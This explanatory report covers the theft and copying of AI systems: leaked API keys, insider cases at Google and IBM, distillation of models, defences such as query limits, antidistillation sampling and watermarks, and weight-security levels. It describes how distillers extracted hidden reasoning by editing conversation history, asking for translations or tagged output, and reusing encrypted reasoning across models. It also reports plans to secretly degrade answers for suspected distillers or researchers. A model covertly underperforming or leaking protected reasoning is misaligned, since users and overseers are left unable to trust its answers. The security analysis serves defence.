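The most useful protection is a credential that expires soon. Microsoft advises customers to replace API keys in working products with logins from Entra, its identity service, which issues temporary tokens. At the worst-case rate of $43,200 a day, a thief could spend $1,800 with a token that lasted an hour, and about $907,000 with a key that worked for three weeks. Temporary tokens help most when a copy turns up in published code or an old log, and less when the thief controls the customer's server and can request new ones.

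Companies that keep using keys can replace them regularly, store them encrypted, and scan their code and apps for keys before release. When a scan finds a leaked key, the company has to cancel the key as well as delete the file containing it, whereas LiteLLM's developers had only deleted the file.

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. At the worst-case rate, a cap of $500 a day would stop a thief after about 17 minutes. It would also stop the customer's own product if the thief was using the same account, so a company may prefer separate accounts and caps for each product. A budget alert that only sends an email doesn't stop the spending until somebody acts on it. Companies that don't use rented models can block them in all their cloud accounts with a central rule, since thieves may otherwise switch them on.

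Alerts can expose a thief before the bill arrives. Brucato provides a rule that detects the error message produced when attackers test whether a login works, though a programmer's mistake can produce the same message. Other warning signs are a newly activated model, a sudden rise in requests, or someone turning off prompt logging. Companies also have to keep the rules up to date. When Amazon introduced a second way to send requests to its models, Sysdig saw attackers using it within 30 days. Those requests did not create the log entry that alarms for the older method relied on.

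Spending caps would do little to protect a restricted model like Mythos, because the provider wants to prevent even a single unauthorised query. The provider would have to give each approved person a separate login, check it on every request and withdraw it when the person no longer needed access. Anthropic's reported experience suggests that hiding the model's address would not be enough.

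## Employees who copy AI technology

An employee has a working login from his employer, so he doesn't need to steal a key or guess a model's address to get past the defences that stop outsiders. He also knows which of the company's many documents matter, and he may remember enough about a training method to use it elsewhere without copying any files. Prosecutors have documented one theft by an employee, at Google, in unusual detail.

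### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. Google trains its own AI models in these centres and rents their computing power to other companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

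The files described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. None of the charges concerned a trained model. Google designs its own machine-learning chips, called TPUs, and links thousands of them together. Ding took internal specifications of the chips and designs for the machines that hold them and the software that divides work among them. He also took equivalent documents for Google's GPU systems, which use chips bought from another company, and for a custom network card that moves data between machines. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

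Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial focused on 105 of them, which prosecutors said contained trade secrets. The Justice Department's lower figure of just over 2,000 pages probably refers to those 105.

Google logged file transfers, including those to outside storage, and used software to watch for confidential data leaving its network. Ding copied text from the original files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. They didn't say why, but a new PDF has a different name and format from the original, so a program looking for copies of known files has less to match. Ding also worked slowly, averaging fewer than four documents a day.

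Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company. That November he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

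### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential. He didn't mention the earlier uploads.

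Google apparently did not search Ding's older transfers at that point. Within days he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he resigned on 26 December. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

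The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer after he had signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. If Google had searched its logs on 8 December, it could have found the files in his first account before he downloaded them.

Google's systems were supposed to raise an alarm if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else. On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague in California scanned Ding's badge at his request to make it look as though he was at work. Either Ding's connection didn't show that he was in China on those days, or nobody acted on the alarm. Google discovered the trick only when it reviewed camera footage on 29 December.

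### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that Google didn't protect the documents well enough for them to be trade secrets, and that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

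The judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld the theft convictions. In June he wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions because the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended in April 2023, while the evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 and later. Prosecutors replied that Ding still had the plan in mind when he downloaded the files in December. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files to another device was a second theft, and he said prosecutors hadn't argued this at trial anyway.

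Judge Chhabria found that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to *Former Google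 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (MLex).

In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four companies and funds connected with MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may not buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds.

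### IBM's file system

Several years earlier, an IBM employee named Xu Jiaqiang took the source code for a clustered file system, which lets many servers store and use the same files at once. He had fixed errors in the system at IBM's Beijing office from 2010 to 2014. It wasn't AI technology, but companies that train large models need this kind of software to supply their computers with data.

IBM kept the code behind a firewall and gave access only to a small group of employees, each of whom needed an official's approval, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced In White Plains Federal Court For Economic Espionage*. Xu, one of those employees, kept a copy when he resigned. He later used it to build a working version of IBM's product, which his new company, Zettakit, called Polaris. Prosecutors said Zettakit sold Polaris to China's national health commission.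 His lawyers said it was only a free trial that would stop working after some months, according to Westfair Online, a business news site.

In 2014 the FBI received a report that someone in China claimed to have IBM's code. Two undercover agents posed as an investor and a project manager who wanted to start a data-storage company. In 2015 Xu sent them a sample of code and then installed the software on computers the FBI had set up. IBM specialists examined both and recognised the company's work. That December, at a hotel near New York, Xu told the agents that the software contained information identifying it as IBM's and that he could write programs to disguise it. The FBI arrested him there.

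Xu pleaded guilty in 2017 to economic espionage and theft of a trade secret, and in January 2018 a judge sentenced him to five years. Prosecutors had asked for up to 11 years and four months. The case shows why losing source code can do more damage than losing design documents. About 15 months after leaving IBM, Xu had a working copy of its product, which was built on what prosecutors called decades of work. Ding would still have had to turn his documents into machines and software.

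### Two undecided cases

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok model. According to xAI's complaint, Li sold nearly $7 million of company shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July, three days before he resigned. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review of security logs, and that Li admitted taking files and trying to hide it, for example by deleting records and renaming files. In September a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI could confirm that he no longer had its files. The order was a precaution, and the court has not decided whether xAI's allegations are true.

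*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint in the other case, which involves speech rather than files. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives discuss research and product plans. OpenAI believed the recorder had been there since about 28 September, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say cameras showed an engineer near the room on several dates, though he had no permission to use it. They also say that on 5 October security staff found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

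OpenAI dismissed the engineer, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has decided the case. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Nothing made public so far shows what the device recorded or whether anyone listened to it.

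### What gave them away

| Person | Material | Time until discovery | What led to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs for chips, machines and software | 19 months from the first upload | His talk to investors |
| Xu, IBM | Source code | Unknown | A report to the FBI |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Confidential files | 17 days | A review of security logs |
| Engineer, OpenAI (alleged) | Conversations | About two days | Staff found the recorder |

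Ding and Xu were caught because they drew attention to themselves. Ding presented his new company to investors. Xu showed IBM's code to undercover agents, after the FBI had heard that somebody in China claimed to have it. An employee who quietly used a former employer's methods in a new job would do neither, so these cases are little help in estimating how many thefts go unnoticed.

Logs are useful only if somebody searches them. Google had a record of Ding's uploads throughout, while xAI says it found Li's within weeks. An employer can search an employee's past transfers whenever he resigns or sets off an alarm, which takes much less work than monitoring everyone closely all the time. Some of the transfers it finds will be innocent, and an honest employee might also give Ding's excuse, that he wanted a record of his own work.

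An alarm for large transfers would have been little help against Ding. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 100 kilobytes per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would total 1.4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much, and he copied them over nearly a year. File monitoring also can't detect an employee who uses a hidden recorder or memorizes information.

### Secrecy, research and changing jobs

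Employers could reduce the risk of theft by limiting what each engineer can see, but engineers need to know about one another's work. Someone who writes software for thousands of connected chips has to understand the chips and the network between them. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to information about all of these, so even strictly limiting him to what he needed would have left him with access to much of what he took.

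At Ding's trial, prosecutors said Google restricted the trade secrets to employees who needed them for their work. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury accepted that Google had done enough to keep the documents secret, but the dispute shows that sharing documents freely inside a company can make it harder to prove in court that they were secret.

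Secrecy also slows research outside the company. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and its competitors built products on it. A company that keeps such a discovery secret may gain a few years' lead, but it loses the improvements that outsiders would have made and published. It may also struggle to hire researchers who want credit for their work.

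California, where Google and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley prosper, because engineers spread knowledge as they moved between companies. Engineers can legally take their general skills to a new job but not their employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate. An engineer who has spent two years learning which training methods fail will avoid them in the next job, without copying anything and perhaps without thinking about where the knowledge came from.

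Lawsuits can therefore discourage people from changing jobs even if they have taken nothing. The order against Li shut him out of most work in his field before any court had decided the case. The judge had a reason to act early, since no later ruling can take secrets back once a competitor has learned them. xAI also sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get the company's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that suit because it described what the employees had done and not any wrongdoing by OpenAI, but she let xAI revise it.

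Ding's lawyer made a similar objection to the criminal case, telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). That was a weak defence for someone who had uploaded more than a thousand files and then signed a false statement about it. In April 2025 Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. American AI companies employ many engineers from China, and those who have copied nothing may also come under suspicion when they visit home or think about starting a business there.

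## Limiting what a service reveals and detecting copying

A provider can't withhold its service's answers from paying customers the way a company can withhold files from most employees, so its defences against copying change the answers or restrict the accounts that request them. Each defence also makes the service worse in some way for honest customers.

### Fewer and coarser scores

The simplest defence is to return less detail, such as coarsely rounded scores or only labels. This makes a model's weights harder to calculate, but it does much less to stop somebody from training a substitute. For example, Wallace and colleagues copied translation systems that returned only text.

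A provider could instead keep the decimals and add a small random error to each score. If the error changes every time, an attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the answers. A hundred repeats reduce the typical error to a tenth of its size. The provider can prevent this by always giving the same input the same error. But the attacker can then send many different inputs and fit the weights to all of the answers, so the errors largely cancel out.

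Customers often need the confidence scores. A bank might automatically block a payment that scores 0.99 for fraud and have a person check one that scores 0.51. If the service returns only "fraud", the bank can't tell the two payments apart. Researchers also need scores to test whether predictions scored 0.9 are right nine times out of ten.

### Query limits and identity checks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, how much a student model learns depends partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the distiller can get. Limiting queries is therefore a reasonable defence against distillation, but a distiller can get round the limit by opening more accounts. At the average rate Anthropic alleges, Alibaba would have needed about 1,640 accounts under a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts. No usable limit would stop the attack that copied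 a small logistic regression in 41 queries, and a strict limit would soon hinder a programmer whose coding assistant sends dozens of requests for each task.

Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers exploited most often. Students and new companies are the customers least likely to have the right paperwork. Resellers can recruit people to pass the checks for them, and a check made when an account opens doesn't stop its owner from reselling access later.

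### Finding distillers among honest customers

Providers also look for accounts that behave unlike ordinary customers. An early detector for image services, PRADA (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), measured how much each new picture differed from the account's earlier ones. In normal use, these differences roughly follow a bell curve, but they don't if an attacker makes artificial pictures by altering others in small, regular steps. In the team's tests, PRADA detected every attack known at the time without a false alarm. It would have much less to detect if an attacker sent ordinary photographs, as Liang and colleagues did.

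Providers of language models look for very large numbers of similar prompts that exercise the same few skills. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate.

Even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than distillers' accounts, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and distillers own a thousand of them. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the 999,000 honest ones will flag 900 distillers' accounts and 999 honest ones.

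| False-alarm rate | Honest accounts flagged | Distillers caught | Share of flagged accounts that are distillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

A second test can reduce the number of honest customers wrongly flagged. If it also catches 90% of distillers and flags 1% of honest accounts, applying it to the 1,899 suspects leaves 810 distillers and about ten honest customers. However, the provider now misses 190 distillers instead of 100. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but a company that legitimately sends millions of similar documents for sorting could fail tests of both volume and repetition.

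### Why spreading the queries works

Distillers can make each account look more ordinary. According to Anthropic, one large reseller network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If 5% of the requests from a distiller's account looked suspicious, compared with 1% from an honest account, then out of 1,000 requests the distiller's account would send about 50 suspicious ones and the honest account about ten. An alarm set at 30 suspicious requests would catch nearly every such distiller and flag fewer than one honest account in a million.

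If the distiller splits the same 1,000 requests among 20 accounts, each account provides too little evidence. Each sends only 50 requests, of which 2.5 on average are suspicious, compared with 0.5 for an equally active honest account. An alarm set at three suspicious requests would catch 46% of the distiller's accounts and flag 1.4% of honest ones, or about 14,000 in a million.

The provider can recover the evidence by linking the 20 accounts and adding up their requests. Anthropic found that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times. A careful distiller can avoid these patterns, or buy access from a reseller whose accounts also serve hundreds of other people.

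Distillers also divide their work among companies. The US agencies describe software that automatically switches to another supplier when one blocks it. They want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they observe. If OpenAI bans an account, for example, the payment card or prompt template it used could help Anthropic find related accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities.

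Sharing is limited because cloud companies such as Amazon promise not to pass customers' inputs to the developers of the models they host. It can also spread mistakes. If the provider in the example sent its list of 1,899 suspects to its competitors, 999 honest customers could each lose access to several services because of one false alarm.

### Answers that teach a student less

A provider that suspects an account of copying its model can give that account answers that are less useful for training. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) change how a model chooses among plausible next tokens so that its reasoning still reaches the right answer but makes a student model trained on it perform worse.

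The provider doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. It makes a second copy of the proxy and changes the weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. Whenever the main model is about to write a token, both proxies also give every possible token a probability. Tokens that the worse proxy prefers more strongly than the normal one get a bonus:

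score = ln(*p*)/*τ* + *λ* × (ln(*q*′) − ln(*q*))/*ε*

Here *p* is the main model's probability for the token, and *q* and *q*′ are the normal and worse proxies' probabilities for the same token. *ε* is the size of the change to the weights, and *λ* sets how strongly the bonus counts. The temperature, *τ*, controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. The model then turns the scores into probabilities in the usual way.

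For example, the main model might give two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1. If the first token gets no bonus and the second gets a bonus of 1, their new weights are 0.60 and 0.40 × e ≈ 1.09. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of 36% and 64%. The model now usually outputs the second token, which was originally less likely but still plausible.

The bonus estimates how much training on each token would harm a student. To measure this directly, the provider would have to train the proxy on every possible next token and test it each time. But to a first approximation, the harm is proportional to how much the token's log-probability rises when the proxy gets worse, so the provider can calculate the bonus for every token at once from two runs of the small proxy.

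Savani and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of seven billion weights and a student of three billion from a different family than the proxy. They compared it with raising the temperature, which also makes a teacher's answers worse for training. Raising the temperature left the student worse than before distillation only when it reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did so while the teacher still got 70% right.

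*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) likewise found that when the teacher lost about 20% of its accuracy, the student lost about 40%, and could end up worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers. But a provider could hardly sell a model that was 20% less accurate. It would have to use the method only on customers it suspected of distillation, and any honest customers it wrongly suspected would also get worse answers.

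The altered text also often contained recurring oddities that a distiller could notice. The US agencies say the accused Chinese companies test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore treats being hard to detect as part of the design. It describes antidistillation sampling and an earlier method as special cases of a single problem, in which the provider has a set of permitted changes to its answers and picks the ones that most harm a range of likely student models.

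Distillers may be able to undo the damage with more training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier tests measured students immediately after distillation, whereas a real developer would go on to use reinforcement learning. They trained small students on answers altered to different degrees:

| Strength of the alteration | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Effect on the student after reinforcement learning |
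|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost none |
| Mild | 30% | Almost none |
| High | 86% | Still worse |

The student models trained on the first two sets of altered answers still did better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Distillation had helped them produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made correct answers more common. The strongest alteration worked only because it made the teacher perform very badly.

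These student models had only half a billion weights, and the team tested just one method of this kind, so a better one may exist. But the results mean that a provider can't judge its defence by testing a student that has had no further training. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences that act on whole batches of answers might work better than those that change single answers.

### Changing answers without telling the customer

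In September 2026 the US agencies advised AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. They want providers to do this without telling the user, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026). Hsiao describes the targets as requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious, but the advisory's summary refers to suspected attempts. At the false-alarm rates above, this difference could affect hundreds of honest customers.

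Secrecy makes the defence more effective. A distiller who gets an error message knows the provider has blocked the request and can try another account, while one who gets subtly bad answers may spend months training on them. But an honest customer who gets such answers won't know to complain and may act on them.

Anthropic had already tried invisible safeguards for a different purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its technical description of the model said that it would secretly make Claude less effective on requests for help with developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the passage. Anthropic used visible safeguards for distillation attempts, as it did for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

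Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by modifying the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations as it ran, or adding a small set of extra weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Much of that traffic would probably have come from AI researchers.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. It said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. From then on, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer the flagged requests instead, and Anthropic would tell the customer each time. Willison welcomed the change but would have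 preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such requests.

The agencies' advice three months later raises the same problem for researchers. A researcher who gets poor test results needs to know whether the model is weak or the provider has interfered. The poor answers that the CISPA researchers got through a reseller of Gemini probably came from a cheaper model, but secretly altered answers could look much the same. A provider could exempt registered researchers, but it would then be choosing who could evaluate its product.

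### Hiding and locking the reasoning

Reasoning traces are the part of the output that distillers want most. Anthropic compared student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning with others trained only on summaries of it. Those trained on the complete reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's defences.

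Hiding the trace doesn't stop a distiller from asking for something similar. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A distiller can also reconstruct a trace from the summary. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model fill in the missing steps from summaries and final answers, then trained a student model on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on the complete traces. Summaries returned by the APIs for Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave the same kind of benefit.

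This seems to conflict with the companies' results. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's student models also learned more from exact traces than from summaries, even after light reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested coding and defensive security, whereas Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics on models with at most three billion weights. The companies may also have used the summaries without asking another model to expand them. Summaries probably hinder some distillers, but the evidence doesn't show how much they hinder a well-equipped laboratory that continues training.

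A provider could shorten the final answers too, but this would harm honest customers as much as distillers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where a researcher and a distiller both need every step.

Both companies have also tried to stop customers from extracting the hidden traces. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers exploited this by editing the earlier part of the conversation, after which Claude decrypted its reasoning and printed it.

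The API now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are the ones that produced the reasoning. If they aren't, it returns an error, or removes the reasoning if the customer has chosen that option. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, but exempting older accounts makes them more valuable to resellers.

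Another trick was to give one model's encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same family, which would reproduce it word for word. Anthropic has responded by preventing older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. On its latest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it, so a distiller can no longer move a stolen conversation to a new account after Anthropic bans the first.

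Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing its early messages with a summary. This now causes an error, so honest developers have to change their software. Anthropic offers its own tool for shortening conversations. Developers who have the reasoning removed may pay for more output, because Claude has to repeat it.

OpenAI has made similar changes. Its API drops reasoning that follows an edited message, and its filters check what a model sends to outside tools in case that includes its reasoning. In the company's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a distiller would need about 500 attempts for each trace instead of two. But distillers repeat whatever works, as one Chinese lab did after testing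 thousands of requests on Claude, so OpenAI's defence also depends on how quickly it notices and blocks new methods. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes detection and enforcement as well as protecting individual answers.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works alone for hours, its reasoning often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, although it isn't always reliable. If customers can't read it, they may not notice a mistake until the agent does something destructive. Outside safety researchers have the same problem because they must rely on the provider's summaries or its staff's account of the model's reasoning.

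### What Anthropic's defences achieved

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The reduction therefore applies to reasoning, and doesn't show that distillers were collecting fewer ordinary answers.

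Besides locking the model's reasoning, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a model that checks for attempts to extract that reasoning. 许 reports that the classifier has caught requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it between special tags. Its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. If that means it blocks up to one honest request in a thousand, a company that sends 10,000 honest requests a day could have up to ten blocked.

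Accounts that keep trying face stricter limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also again charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. This makes failed attempts expensive for distillers, but honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack.

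Only Anthropic can check the 90% to 99% reduction, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Its totals from before and after would both leave out a distiller whose method it hasn't noticed. The range is also wide. If a distiller had been collecting 100 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave ten billion and a 99% cut one billion. Epoch AI estimated that about four billion tokens were enough to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models, so the difference could determine whether the distiller succeeds.

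The defences also cost Anthropic money, because distillers pay for what they use. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Opus 4.6's average price of $15 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $15 million. Anthropic also warns that distillers will move to providers with weaker defences.

### Watermarks

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. The method of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before the model writes each new token. It then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

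If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 130 million texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of four standard deviations, which gives about three false positives in 100,000.

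A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up a faint version of the pattern. It might choose green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 tokens, that would mean two extra green ones, which could easily be chance. In a million tokens, it would mean 10,000 extra, or 20 standard deviations. The provider can therefore test a suspected copy by collecting a large number of its answers. It has to leave out repeated phrases, because the test assumes that each token is independent evidence. It should also run the test on unrelated models to check that they don't favour the green tokens too.

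Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, detected traces of a watermark in a student model when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. A result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

Watermarks that a student model learns from its teacher don't always survive. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, found that further training on ordinary text removed them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, removed them by paraphrasing the training data or by correcting the student's choice of tokens as it generated text. The second method preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

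A watermark that survives proves only that the provider's text was in the training data. The developer may have taken the text from websites where customers had posted it. The provider could give each account its own key to find out which account supplied the text, but it would have to test a million keys. At three false positives in 100,000, about 30 innocent accounts would match, so the provider would need a much stricter threshold.

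Google has used a text watermark in Gemini, mainly to identify AI-written text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses and found no loss of quality in users' ratings. The public accusations against the Chinese developers rest on account records, not on watermarks.

### Fingerprints and planted mistakes

A service that returns only labels can make copies detectable by occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose. DAWN (Szyller, Atli and colleagues, 2019) changes the labels for fewer than 0.5% of an account's queries, which it chooses with a secret key. A substitute trained on those answers tends to repeat the mistakes, so the provider can test a suspected copy by sending it the same queries. Honest customers get the wrong answers too, which a hospital or bank might not accept even at that rate. An attacker could query two services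 and keep only the answers on which they agree, which would remove most of the planted mistakes.

A fingerprint uses peculiarities that the model already has, so the provider doesn't have to change any answers. The provider might collect 50 inputs on which its model makes unusual mistakes and try them on the suspected copy. If unrelated models repeat each mistake 10% of the time, an unrelated model should match on about five. If the suspect matches on 20, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is about one in 40 million.

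That figure is accurate only if the 10% is. Two companies that start from the same public model, or train on the same public pictures, will share some mistakes without copying each other, so the provider needs to measure the rate on models similar to the suspect but known to be independent. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude is weaker evidence than a match on unusual mistakes, because a lot of Claude's text is on the web, and a distiller can easily delete the name before training.

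## Protecting weights and training pipelines

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the provider, so query limits and hidden reasoning don't stop them. Locking the weights away isn't practical while the model is in use. Each group of chips serving customers needs its own copy in memory, so a popular model is stored on thousands of machines at once. Researchers also need the weights to train the model further and study how it works. Providers therefore try to let many people and machines use the weights but very few read or move them.

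### RAND's five security levels

Much of today's vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from RAND's 2024 study, which lists 38 attack techniques, including malicious code, stolen passwords, eavesdropping, data-centre break-ins, compromised suppliers and blackmail. Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. A company with well-secured software can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure server.

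RAND grades defences by the attackers they should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Second login check, access records, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, tests by outside hackers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | No direct reading of weights, approval by two people |
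| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Level 3 also requires two independent layers of defence, level 4 requires four and level 5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

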